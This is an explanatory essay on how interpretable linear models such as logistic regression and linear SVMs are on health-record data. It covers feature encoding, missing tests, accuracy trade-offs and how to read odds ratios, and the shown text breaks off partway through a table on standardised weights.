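# The interpretability of linear models on health data

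## What it means to call a linear model interpretable by design

A linear model predicts an outcome by multiplying each input by a fixed weight, learned in training, and adding up the results. Two common kinds in health research are logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an outcome, and the linear support vector machine (SVM), which sorts patients into two groups. Both are often called interpretable by design, meaning that the form of the model shows how it reaches its output, without an explanation added afterwards. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer for clinical researchers, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) put logistic regression in this class and liken it to the scoring systems that doctors already use. How useful the label is depends on the model's inputs and on what someone hopes to learn from the weights.

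### The linear score

A feature is one input to the model, such as age, serum creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) or a recorded diagnosis, which enters as 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not. A weight, or coefficient, is the number the model multiplies that feature by. The products plus a constant make up the linear score, which Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, write as

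β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ

where the x's are one patient's features, β₁ to βₚ are the weights and β₀ is the constant. Training means choosing the weights that best fit past patients with known outcomes. "Linear" only has a meaning relative to a list of features, as Lin and colleagues point out. If someone adds the square of age to the list, the model is still linear in its features, though its predictions now bend with age.

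Logistic regression treats the score as log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability of the outcome, so p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, a score of −2 about 12% and a score of 2 about 88%. Each extra point adds the same amount to the log-odds but not to the probability. Going from 0 to 1 raises a patient's probability from 50% to 73%, while going from 3 to 4 raises it only from 95% to 98%.

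A linear SVM classifies a patient by whether their score is above or below zero. The points where the score is exactly zero form a flat boundary between the two groups, and training places that boundary so that the margin is as wide as the data allow. The further the score is from zero, the further the patient is from the boundary. The score isn't a probability, so a doctor who wants a risk in percent needs an extra step to convert it.

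### A model small enough to add up by hand

The simplest clinical example is a points score, a linear model whose weights are small whole numbers. *The diagnosis of strep throat in adults in the emergency room* (1981) reports a logistic regression on adults who came to an urban emergency room with a sore throat. Four features predicted whether a throat culture would grow group A streptococcus: exudate (pus) on the tonsils, swollen and tender lymph nodes at the front of the neck, a history of fever, and no cough. The Centor score, which came out of this work, gives one point for each feature.

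| Signs present | Published probability of strep | Log-odds | Probability if the score is −3.7 plus 1 per sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | −3.7 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 6.5% | −2.7 | 6.3% |
| 2 | 15.4% | −1.7 | 15.4% |
| 3 | 31.6% | −0.8 | 33.2% |
| 4 | 55.7% | 0.2 | 57.4% |

Each extra sign raises the log-odds by very nearly 1, so a constant of −3.7 and four weights of 1 reproduce the published table to within two percentage points. The equal weights are rounded, but they are close enough for a sum people do in their heads. Aalbers, O'Brien and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting streptococcal pharyngitis in adults in primary care*, pooled 21 studies with 4,839 patients. Their figures for each sign taken separately give weights of about 1.3 for exudate, 1.1 for tender nodes, 1.0 for no cough and 0.8 for fever.

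The constant is more of a problem because it reflects how common strep was in one emergency room, where 17.1% of the patients had it. A doctor elsewhere can check every step of the Centor sum and still get the wrong probability. Across all the validation studies, Aalbers and colleagues found no significant difference between predicted and observed infections. But when they split the studies by how common strep was, the score predicted 43% too many infections among patients with two or three signs in the low-prevalence places, and 23% too few in the high-prevalence ones.

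### Three things "interpretable" can mean

The Centor score is clearly not a black box, but it is harder to say which property makes it interpretable and whether a larger linear model has that property too. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and distinguished three senses of transparency. Simulatability means that a person can work through the whole calculation from the inputs and weights in reasonable time. Decomposability means that every input, weight and step has its own intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, researchers understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that training arrives at a single solution. Researchers still use this scheme, for example to sort the candidate models in *Interpretable ML Under the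 Microscope* (2026).

A linear model that predicts death in hospital from age, systolic blood pressure, heart rate, creatinine and a diagnosis of heart failure is interpretable in all three senses. It needs five multiplications and five additions, which anyone with a calculator can do in a minute. A doctor would recognise every feature, and the training procedure is well understood.

Now give the model 5,000 features. At five seconds per feature, one prediction takes a person about seven hours, so simulatability has gone. Algorithmic transparency mostly survives, although with more features than patients the single solution is only guaranteed if training includes something like a ridge penalty, which charges the model for large weights. (A lasso penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so a model that starts with 5,000 features may end with thirty and become a lot easier to follow.)

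Decomposability depends on what the 5,000 features are. "Recorded diagnosis of asthma" has a plain meaning however long the list is, but "slope of creatinine over 48 hours, times an indicator for a missing lactate test" does not. Lipton argues that linear models often need heavily engineered features like the second to match the performance of neural networks, which can work on nearly raw data. He cites work on clinical records in which linear models approached the performance of a recurrent neural network only with features that made them no longer decomposable. A linear model's inputs can therefore be harder to understand than those of the neural network it is compared with.

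*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) separates these senses less than Lipton does. It defines a simulatable model as one that is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent, so even a five-feature model would not count as simulatable if its readers couldn't make sense of one feature. Lipton's looser version is more useful for health data because it allows a model to lose one property and keep the others, as usually happens when features are added.

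### Why not explain a black box instead

A hospital could train any complicated model and then use a separate method, such as SHAP or LIME, to list how much each feature contributed to each prediction. This is called a post-hoc explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case against this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018).

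Her main argument is that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched it everywhere would be the same model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one patient in ten, and the doctor cannot tell which one.

Matching another model's outputs isn't enough either. US courts use a proprietary system called COMPAS to predict who will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history both correlate with race, so the approximation could put weight on race even if COMPAS never used it. The misleading explanation was a linear model with a readable weight, which people took as a fact about COMPAS although it described only the approximation.

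There are also practical arguments for interpretable models. A doctor can see that the Centor score doesn't include whether the patient has a child at home with confirmed strep, and can adjust for it. With a black box, the doctor may not know whether the model already counted such a factor. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistyped 1% of them, most forms would contain at least one error. This last argument applies even more strongly to a linear model with 5,000 features. Rudin is defending small models, or models with some other constraint that helps a human reader, and cites the old finding that people can handle about seven things at once.

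The philosopher Alex John London takes the opposite view, which Grote (2023) describes in *The Allure of Simplicity*. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands because trials show that they work, and London would hold prediction models to the same standard. Grote answers that drug effects carry over from trials to ordinary practice better than a model's accuracy does, since a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. This seems right, but the Centor figures show that a fully transparent score has the same problem.

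### What simplicity costs in accuracy

Rudin's case is much weaker if the simple model predicts worse. Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, and says that on structured data with meaningful features, logistic regression often does about as well as neural networks or boosted trees. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) maintain this claim in a later survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, but grant that very small models almost always lose some accuracy.

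Most comparisons use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

*Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026) supports Rudin. It compares models that predict emergency hospital admissions over 12 months from the English primary-care records of elderly patients. In cross-validation, which rotates patients between training and testing, a graph neural network scored 0.712 and a lasso logistic regression 0.705. On a held-out test set, the logistic regression scored 0.733, a random forest (an average over many decision trees) 0.710 and the neural network 0.702. The ranking reversed between two tests on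 the same database, so the models are probably about equally good.

On surgical records, however, gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, did better than logistic regression. In *A Domain-Structured Ensemble Framework for Perioperative Outcome Prediction* (2026), boosting reached an AUC of 0.849 on 74 predictors, while logistic regression and a random forest scored between 0.809 and 0.821. Boosting therefore ordered about three or four more pairs of patients correctly in every hundred. The random forest is no easier to interpret than boosting, and it gained little or nothing over logistic regression.

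The wider evidence also counts slightly against Rudin's position. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) gives typical reported values of 0.78 to 0.80 for logistic regression and 0.83 to 0.87 for boosting, but cautions that diseases, features and sample sizes all differ between the studies. In *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data*, Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut (2026) describe newer rivals, networks that learn from many tables before they are given a hospital's own data. They report that one of these, TabPFN v2, beat all previous methods on datasets of up to 10,000 samples. It is therefore fair to say that linear models lose little accuracy on many clinical tables, but not that they lose none.

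The comparisons on primary-care and surgical records tested each model on patients from the same source that trained it. The result can change at a new hospital, and Lin and colleagues work out when. Suppose the linear part of the relationship is the same in both hospitals, but the flexible model has also learned a nonlinear effect of size 1 in the first hospital, and only a fraction a of that effect exists in the second. Using the effect leaves a squared error of (1−a)², and ignoring it, as a linear model does, leaves a². Ignoring it is therefore better whenever a is below one half. The exact threshold depends on simplifying assumptions, such as the same spread of feature values in both hospitals. Using a linear model doesn't help when the linear part itself changes, which is roughly what happened to the Centor constant.

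### Grote's doubt and his defence

Grote thinks simple models may not be enough for medicine. He distinguishes a strong version of interpretability by design, which uses regressions or decision trees, from a moderate version, which builds interpretable parts into a deep network. He argues that a regression is unlikely to be an equal substitute for a deep network that does exceptionally well at a clinical task.

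His examples are mostly medical images, where there is little dispute. Rudin and colleagues agree that neural networks have the advantage on raw data, such as images, where a single pixel means nothing alone. Their claim about logistic regression is for tables with meaningful columns. In *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, Bektaş and Gönen (2025) endorse Rudin's position for medicine but concede that simple scores may lack accuracy on complex datasets. Brain recordings are closer to images than to laboratory tables, unless someone first converts the signal into meaningful features.

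Grote nevertheless defends interpretable design, on conditions. He thinks whether interpretable models are less accurate is an empirical question that a new architecture could reopen at any time. If they are less accurate, he still prefers a model that people understand reasonably well and that stays stable across settings to one that performs brilliantly under some conditions and can fail badly under others, because wrong diagnoses lead to wrong treatment. His main example is a mammography network that compares each lesion with prototypes learned from radiologists' markings. Its AUROC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91, and he admits it is unclear how an unconstrained network would have compared. His argument supports a research programme on interpretable models more than it supports logistic regression.

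### Three readings of a weight

Rudin remarks in passing that explaining how a model works is different from explaining how the world works. Someone interpreting a weight also needs to separate two kinds of claim about the world, those about statistical patterns and those about causes, because a pattern alone does not establish a cause. Suppose the five-feature model of death in hospital has a weight of 0.4 on creatinine, measured in mg/dL.

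The mechanical reading is that the model's score goes up by 0.4 if a clerk changes the creatinine entry from 1 to 2 and nothing else. The associational reading is that, among patients in the data who are alike on the other four features, those with higher creatinine die in hospital more often. The causal reading is that lowering a patient's creatinine would lower that patient's risk of dying.

The mechanical reading is true by construction, however many features the model has. The associational reading requires enough data and a reasonable fit, and always depends on which other features are in the model. The causal reading requires knowledge from outside the model. For creatinine it is doubtful, since a treatment that only cleared creatinine from the blood would leave the kidneys just as sick. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that explanations of a predictive model describe associations, not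 causes.

A writer can easily shift from one reading to the next without noticing. Lipton illustrates decomposability with a weight that represents the strength of association between a feature and the outcome, but that description already goes beyond what the model computes.

So "interpretable by design" can hold for one reading of a weight and fail for another. Lipton gives the example of a model of flu risk, where the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency, presumably because people at high risk are more likely to get the vaccine. The models with and without those features are equally transparent, and the mechanical reading is exact in each. The associational readings can also both be right, since they compare different groups of patients. But the vaccine can't both raise and lower the same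 person's risk of flu, so the causal reading of at least one weight is wrong.

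## Choosing features from health records

In Lipton's flu example, the sign of the weight on vaccination depended on which other features the model included. A feature's encoding can change a weight just as much. The model's builder has to turn each patient's record into a row of numbers, and the record contains measurements that are dangerous when too high or too low, gaps where nobody ordered a test, and codes entered to get a bill paid. How the builder handles these largely determines, before training starts, what each weight can mean.

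### Measurements that are safest in the middle

A linear model has one weight per feature, so a rise in body temperature from 35°C to 36°C must change the score by the same amount as a rise from 38°C to 39°C. Many clinical measurements don't have such a constant relationship with risk. *Non-linear relationships in clinical research* (Chesnaye, van Diepen and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of blood potassium and body mass index (BMI), where the risk is highest at both extremes and lowest in between.

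Suppose the log-odds of death are +1 at 35°C, 0 at 37°C and +1 at 39°C, and a hospital has equal numbers of patients at each temperature. An upward-sloping line fits the feverish patients but underestimates the risk for the cold ones, and a downward-sloping line does the reverse. The best fit gives temperature a weight of exactly zero, so the model predicts the average risk of 65% for everyone, when the true risks are 73%, 50% and 73%.

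The mechanical reading of this zero weight is still correct, since changing the temperature doesn't change the score. But someone who reads it as a description of the data will wrongly conclude that temperature is unrelated to death. The zero also depends on which patients came to the hospital. Without the cold patients the weight would be +0.5 per degree, and without the feverish ones −0.5, though the risk at each temperature is the same in all three cases.

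Comparing predictions with outcomes at each temperature reveals the error. At 37°C, the model predicts that 65% of patients will die, but only 50% do. Chesnaye and colleagues recommend plotting these gaps, called residuals, against the feature and looking for a pattern. In an example from *A clinician’s guide for developing a prediction model*, a straight line explains less than 1% of the variation in the outcome, and a curve explains more than 98%.

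*Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression* (Ma, Dhiman and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 118 studies published in July 2020. Only 18 reported checking for curved relationships between predictors and the outcome or using a method that handles them, while 67 cut their measurements into categories.

### What bins cost

The simplest fix is to divide a measurement into categories, or bins. The temperature model could have bins for below 36°C, 36–38°C and above 38°C. The middle bin is the reference category, which has no weight of its own, and each outer bin gets a weight of +1 relative to it, which is easy for anyone to read. *Statistical Analysis in the German National Cohort (NAKO)* adds that bins can match disease stages and make results comparable with earlier studies that used the same cut points. Sometimes the records don't contain an exact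 number. *Use of generalised additive models to categorise continuous variables in clinical prediction* describes a study of lung disease in which some records described breathing as normal or fast instead of giving a breathing rate.

Splitting a continuous variable into bands makes its effect on the prediction jump at every boundary and stay flat in between. *Open your black box classifier* (Lisboa, 2023) points out that, with ten-year age bands, the model treats a 39-year-old as more like a 30-year-old than a 40-year-old.

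Collins, Ogundimu and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the impact of different approaches for handling continuous predictors*, measured how dividing continuous predictors into bins affects accuracy. They predicted hip fractures with Cox regression, a linear model for the time until an event, which they trained on samples of women from English general practices and tested on 61,563 women in Scotland. They measured accuracy with the c-index, a version of the AUROC for time-to-event data. With 2,000 fractures in the training sample, the c-index was 0.888 when the model fitted straight lines to age and BMI, 0.875 when each was cut into fifths, and 0.786 when each was split at the median. Curves did no better than straight lines, so binning lost information here without fixing any problem with the straight-line fit.

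Choosing the cut point with the smallest p-value gave a still worse score of 0.772. When trained on data with only 25 fractures, such a model scored 0.857 on the training sample but 0.763 in Scotland. A drop of that size is a typical sign that the cut points fit chance patterns in the training sample.

Bins can also reverse the apparent direction of an effect. Lopez-Ayala, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Dealing with continuous variables and modelling non-linear associations in healthcare data*, fitted three logistic regressions to data on 501 patients with acute meningitis, to predict whether the cause was bacterial. The third model used splines, which are flexible curves. Some of the weights were:

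| Feature | Straight lines | Two bins | Splines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.007 per year | −1.451 if 3 or older | −0.405 and 2.916 |
| Glucose in spinal fluid | −0.026 per mg/dL | −1.701 if 62 mg/dL or more | −0.212 and 0.133 |
| Male sex | −0.218 | −0.159 | −0.308 |

In the first model, bacterial meningitis becomes slightly more likely with each year of age. In the second, being three or older cuts the odds to about a quarter. The likely reason is that the risk is high in infants, falls, and then rises again later, so the second model's age bins capture the early fall while the first model's straight line averages over all ages. The weight on sex also changed, although sex entered all three models in the same form.

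### Splines and additive models

A spline consists of separate pieces that join at chosen points, called knots. Splines with straight pieces are the easiest to read, because the slope of each piece is the change in the model's output per unit of the feature. With a knot at 37°C, the temperature model would have a slope of −0.5 per degree below 37°C and +0.5 per degree above it.

Lopez-Ayala and colleagues used restricted cubic splines, which curve smoothly between the outer knots and are straight beyond them. Splines need little data for their flexibility, since a spline with three knots has only two weights, compared with five for six bins. But readers can't interpret the weights individually. For example, the glucose weight of −0.212 is the slope only below the lowest knot, at 11.8 mg/dL. Above that, the slope depends on both weights.

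The remedy is to plot the curve or list odds ratios relative to a chosen value. Compared with a glucose level of 50 mg/dL, the odds of bacterial meningitis were 4.4 times as high at 40, about a third as high at 60 and at 100, and 1.4 times as high at 150. Lopez-Ayala and colleagues present the rise at high levels as something the simpler models missed. The rise may be real, but the 95% confidence interval at 150 runs from 0.39 to 5.06, so the data provide little information about that end of the curve, and a plot without the interval would hide this uncertainty.

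An additive model has a curve for every feature:

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Logistic regression is the special case of a generalized additive model in which every curve is a straight line, fₖ(xₖ) = wₖxₖ, as Cui, Fritz and colleagues (2019) note in *A Factored Generalized Additive Model for Clinical Decision Support*. With curves, the contributions still add up, so a doctor can look up a patient's value on each curve and sum the results. Many versions control how wiggly each curve is by penalizing bending, so the analyst doesn't have to choose knots. But a model with thirty measurements now has thirty graphs instead of a single number for each feature, and whether doctors read such graphs correctly is a separate question.

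The gain in accuracy from using an additive model instead of logistic regression varies. When Cui and colleagues predicted kidney injury after surgery, the two barely differed, with an AUROC of 0.794 for logistic regression and 0.800 and 0.803 for two additive models. The gap was larger for respiratory failure, at 0.650 against 0.708 and 0.713, though with far fewer cases and wide confidence intervals. A model that also let some features change the effects of others reached 0.824 for kidney injury. This suggests that combinations of features mattered more for kidney injury than curved effects of single features did, and a plain additive model, like plain logistic regression, can't represent combinations.

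The Microsoft researcher Rich Caruana goes much further in his slides for *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, telling people in healthcare to avoid linear and logistic regression because "they're not accurate and they lie". This is too strong, since straight lines did as well as curves in the hip-fracture results, but he is right about cases like the temperature example. He also warns that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human decisions or policies, such as a treatment that doctors start at a fixed threshold. This is another good reason to plot curves first, because a straight line would smooth out these jumps. If a curve turns out to be nearly straight, the analyst can use a single weight for that feature instead and lose very little.

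### Tests that nobody ordered

A missing laboratory value often means no doctor asked for the test. Doctors order tests when they suspect something, so whether a value is missing is related to how sick the patient is.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how strong this relationship is. They used the records of 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals in one year. For each of 272 common tests, they fitted a logistic regression that predicted survival three years later from age, sex, race and whether the test was ordered, leaving out the result. Whether a test was ordered was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. For 211 of these, patients with an order were more likely to die, and blood gas tests had some of the strongest associations. Patients with an order were less likely to die for the other 22,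 which included cholesterol and prostate tests that the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

Researchers compared how well each test's result predicted survival with how well its timing did, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the last test of the same kind. Either the result or the timing improved predictions for 174 tests, and for 118 of those the timing was the better predictor. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so the hour of a test can indicate how ill the patient is. Among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with a high count at that hour.

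Each model in this study deliberately used only one type of test and left out diagnoses and drugs, so timing would probably explain less in a fuller model. The data are also about twenty years old and come from one city. Other hospitals have different testing habits, so the exact counts shouldn't hold elsewhere, but it would be surprising if test orders were unrelated to illness anywhere.

An analyst can deal with gaps in the records by dropping every patient who has one, but this selects for sick people. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Those in class 4 of a standard physical status scale had laboratory results on five times as many days as those in class 1, the healthiest. The weights of a model trained only on complete records would therefore describe an unusually sick group.

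Another option is imputation, which fills each gap with an average or an estimate from the patient's other values. This keeps every patient in the data, but simple versions assume that untested patients resemble tested patients with similar records, which the Boston results make doubtful.

The third option is to add an indicator, a feature that is 1 if the test was not done and 0 if it was. *The Missing Covariate Indicator Method is Nearly Valid Almost Always* (2021) gives the usual form, in which the analyst also replaces the missing value with 0. If M is the indicator and x the test result, the score contains

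β₁(1 − M)x + β₂M

The weight β₂ on "creatinine not done" is easy to misread because it compares untested patients with tested patients who have the filled-in value, so its sign can depend on that value. Suppose a model has a constant of −3 and a weight of 0.4 per mg/dL on creatinine, and untested patients actually have log-odds of −2.8. If the analyst fills the gaps with 0, β₂ has to be +0.2, so a missing test appears to raise the risk. But this compares untested patients with tested patients whose creatinine is 0, and no such patients exist. If the analyst instead fills the gaps with a typical value of 1, untested patients already get −3 + 0.4 = −2.6, so β₂ has to be −0.2. The two models make identical predictions for every patient.

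A weight on "test not done" describes the difference in risk between patients whose doctors ordered the test and patients whose doctors didn't. In the Boston data, patients who had a white blood cell test had 1.45 times the odds of dying of those who didn't, after adjustment for age, sex and race. That corresponds to a weight of +0.37 on "test ordered" or −0.37 on "test not done", but the negative weight is not evidence that patients would live longer if doctors stopped ordering the test.

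The comparison is clearer when "missing" is one category among several. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) classifies each of ten markers of bodily strain as healthy, unhealthy or missing. Healthy is the reference category, so the weight on "missing" compares untested patients with patients whose result was healthy. But cholesterol and triglycerides came from the same blood test, and everyone without a triglyceride value also lacked a cholesterol value. The researchers had to leave out one of the two "missing" indicators, so the weight on the other applies to the whole blood test rather than to a single marker.

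Later work confirms that missingness indicators can help prediction. *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (2025) reports that the indicators gave logistic regression a useful signal, whether it was trained on the full set of patients or only 20 or 50. Analysts can also combine them with more careful imputation, as *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) does for bloodstream infections from central lines.

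A missing-test indicator is risky because its meaning depends on local testing habits. If a hospital starts testing everyone on admission, the indicator becomes 0 for all patients, and the model scores many healthy people as if a doctor had been worried enough to order the test. A test can also be missing because the patient died before anyone could order it. The indicator then partly records the outcome, and the model will look better in development than it can be in use.

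Additive models are useful for finding such problems. In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen and Tan (2023) use them to study why values are missing and to detect risks from imputation. If an analyst has filled every gap with the average, for example, the untested patients all fall at one point on the curve, and a sudden dip or spike there can reveal them. With a straight line, the same patients would shift the weights only a little, and nobody would notice. Caruana advises training a first model with a separate code for missing values and imputing nothing until someone has looked at the curves.

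### Codes, ratios and other derived features

A recorded diagnosis is harder to interpret than it looks. A 1 means that someone entered a code, and a 0 can mean that the patient doesn't have the disease, that nobody has found it yet, or that the doctor billed for something else. Agniel and colleagues point out that a diabetes code carries the date of diagnosis, not onset, and that payment rules can influence a code more than the reason for the visit does. They cite a study in which financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased the number of new diagnoses. After a change like that, the patients with a depression code are a different group, probably with milder illness on average, and the weight a model learned before the change no longer fits them.

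Verheij, Curcin and colleagues (2018), in *Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data*, trace the difficulty to the records' main purpose, managing the care of individual patients. When Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011), in *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, checked record data on pneumonia against a reliable reference, errors in only a minority of cases shifted the measured death rate substantially. They found errors by reviewing cases by hand, which is slow but is still the most direct way to learn what a code means in a particular hospital.

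When a feature has several categories, their weights depend on which one is the reference. Suppose the log-odds of some disease are 0 for people who never smoked, 0.3 for former smokers and 0.8 for current smokers. With "never" as the reference, former smokers get a weight of +0.3. With "current" as the reference, they get −0.5, and a careless reader might think that having smoked is protective. The choice of reference doesn't affect the predictions unless training includes a lasso penalty, which can merge a category with the reference by setting its weight to zero.

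A good test for a feature calculated from others is to ask a doctor how two patients differ if they are one unit apart on that feature and the same on all the rest. Lung compliance, which Cui and colleagues calculated as the volume of a breath divided by the peak pressure, passes on its own. A low value can come from a small breath or a high pressure, but doctors use the ratio and know what a low value means.

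The coefficient on BMI in the same dataset can't be read as the difference in score between two patients who match on every other feature, because height and weight are also features. BMI is weight divided by the square of height, so two patients with the same height and weight must have the same BMI. The coefficient still gives the change in score when a programmer changes only the BMI entry, but the altered record describes no possible patient.

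The same list includes the fraction of the operation that a patient spent with blood pressure below 55, below 60 and below 65 mmHg. Time below 55 counts towards all three. The weight on "below 60" therefore only adds to the weight on "below 65", and it could be negative even in a model where any time at low pressure raises the score.

Principal component analysis replaces correlated features with a smaller number of weighted sums, chosen to keep as much of the variation between patients as possible. For systolic and diastolic blood pressure, put on a common scale, the first component is 0.71 times one plus 0.71 times the other. If the model uses only this component, with a weight of 0.5, each pressure has an effective weight of about 0.35. The effective weights of the original measurements can always be calculated this way. But the two weights here are equal because of how the pressures vary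 together, and they would be equal even if only one pressure were related to the outcome. When a component combines two hundred laboratory values, a one-unit increase in it no longer corresponds to anything a doctor has a name for.

Word counts from clinical notes are easy to misinterpret because every feature has a familiar name. The weight on "pneumonia" applies to every mention of the word, including "no sign of pneumonia" and "mother died of pneumonia", so it is not a weight on the disease itself. Longer notes also contain more of most words, and doctors tend to write more about patients who worry them. Counting two-word phrases such as "no pneumonia" catches some of the negations but adds many more features. A practical check is to read the notes of the patients whose scores the word raises most. If the word comes from a template that one ward pastes into every note, the weight reflects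 that ward's use of the template.

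## Reading the weights of a logistic regression and a linear SVM

Once the builder has settled on the features, training gives each of them a weight. It takes some arithmetic to get from a weight to a statement about patients, and the arithmetic differs between logistic regression and the linear SVM. An invented model of death in hospital is enough to show most of it:

log-odds of death = −3 + 0.5 × (decades of age over 60) + 0.7 × (mg/dL of creatinine above 1) + 1.0 × (1 if confused, 0 if not)

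The model measures age from 60 and creatinine from 1, so the constant corresponds to a realistic patient, a clear-headed 60-year-old with a creatinine of 1. If the model measured both from zero, the three weights would be the same, but the constant would be −6.7 and would correspond to a newborn with no creatinine in the blood.

### From odds ratios to risks

An event with probability p has odds of p/(1−p), so a risk of 20% means odds of 0.25. Adding a weight to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e raised to that weight, a factor known as the odds ratio. Confusion has a weight of 1.0, so its odds ratio is e^1.0, or about 2.72.

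| Patient | Confused | Log-odds | Odds | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 60, creatinine 1 | No | −3.0 | 0.050 | 4.7% |
| Aged 60, creatinine 1 | Yes | −2.0 | 0.135 | 11.9% |
| Aged 80, creatinine 2 | No | −1.3 | 0.273 | 21.4% |
| Aged 80, creatinine 2 | Yes | −0.3 | 0.741 | 42.6% |

Confusion multiplies the odds by 2.72 for both patients. But it adds 7 percentage points to the younger patient's risk and 21 to the older one's, and the ratio of the two risks is 2.5 for the younger and 2.0 for the older. With p₀ as the risk without confusion, the conversion is

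risk ratio = odds ratio / (1 − p₀ + p₀ × odds ratio)

When the baseline risk p₀ is very small, the denominator is close to 1 and the odds ratio is nearly the same as the risk ratio. *Log Odds and the Interpretation of Logit Models* (Norton and Dowd, 2018) reports that the two differ substantially once the baseline risk is above about 10%. Dividing the weight by four gives roughly the largest change in risk that one unit of the feature can produce, which happens when the risk is near 50%. For confusion, this is about 25 percentage points.

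An odds ratio is convenient because the same number applies to every patient, and the odds ratios for different factors can be multiplied together. In *From Klebsiella and Candida to artificial intelligence*, Giacobbe, Marelli and colleagues (2025), a group that includes infectious-disease doctors in Genoa, think odds ratios give clinicians a usable sense of risk. They cite the Giannella score, which predicts bloodstream infection in patients who already carry a drug-resistant *Klebsiella*. Its odds ratios include 1.65 for admission to intensive care, 1.87 for an abdominal procedure and 3.07 for chemotherapy or radiation. A patient with both intensive care and chemotherapy has 1.65 × 3.07 = 5.1 times the odds of a patient with neither. To convert this into a risk, a doctor also needs to know the risk for a patient with neither. If that is 2%, the risk with both is 9%, and if it is 20%, the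 risk with both is 56%.

Researchers often read an odds ratio as a risk ratio. *What's the Risk* (George, Stead and Ganti, 2020) cites reviews that found this mistake in 26% of 151 studies in obstetrics and gynaecology and in 23% of studies on obesity. The mistake can make an effect look much larger than it is. In an example from *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes*, a subsidy for rapid malaria tests had an odds ratio of 2.7 for getting tested, almost the same as the odds ratio for confusion above. The risk ratio was only 1.45, because about half of the people without the subsidy got tested anyway. Clinical trials seem to be less affected. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011) examined 193 trials with a yes-or-no primary outcome from five major medical journals. Only 24 reported an odds ratio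 for that outcome, though in five of those it differed from the risk ratio by more than 100%.

In the best-known case, *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization* reported an odds ratio of 0.60 for the referral of women compared with men, and the same ratio for Black patients compared with white patients. The press took this to mean that Black women were 40% less likely to be recommended for the procedure, and the White House held meetings about it. The researchers and the journal's editors later agreed that the odds ratios had been confusing and had led the media to overstate the gap, according to California Healthline's *MINORITY HEALTH*.

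Doctors referred 84.7% of the women and 90.6% of the men, and the same percentages of Black and white patients, respectively. The risk ratio for referral is therefore 0.93, a reduction of 7%. That figure can also mislead, because 15.3% of women and 9.4% of men were not referred, which makes women 63% more likely to go without a referral. Both ratios are correct but give very different impressions on their own, whereas the two referral percentages are much harder to misread.

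### Units and standardising

Some countries report creatinine in mg/dL and others in µmol/L, and 1 mg/dL is 88.4 µmol/L. At a hospital that uses µmol/L, the weight would be 0.7/88.4 = 0.0079 instead of 0.7. The predictions would be identical, but the odds ratio per unit would be 1.008 instead of 2.01, and a reader skimming the results table could mistake creatinine for a negligible feature.

Norton and Dowd fitted a logistic regression to survey data on 16,278 American adults under 65 to predict who was taking prescription drugs. The odds ratio was 2.32 for being female and 1.04 for each additional year of age, which compounds to 4.7 over 40 years.

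A common remedy is to standardise by dividing each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies between patients. (Analysts usually subtract the average as well, which changes only the constant.) Each weight then gives the change in log-odds per standard deviation. Multiplying the original weight by the standard deviation gives the same number. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a guide from the software library scikit-learn, shows this with data on American wages. Union membership had the largest raw weight, but age, experience and education had the largest weights after standardising.

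The scaled weights can safely be compared, as the guide concludes, but only for one group of people at a time, because the standard deviations used to scale them depend on the people in the data. Suppose two wards use the invented model of death in hospital. On the general ward, ages have a standard deviation of 15 years and 10% of patients are confused. On the geriatric ward, the standard deviation is 5 years and half of the patients are confused. Creatinine has a standard deviation of 0.6 mg/dL on both.

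| Feature | Weight | Standardised, general ward | Standardised, geriatric ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, per decade | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
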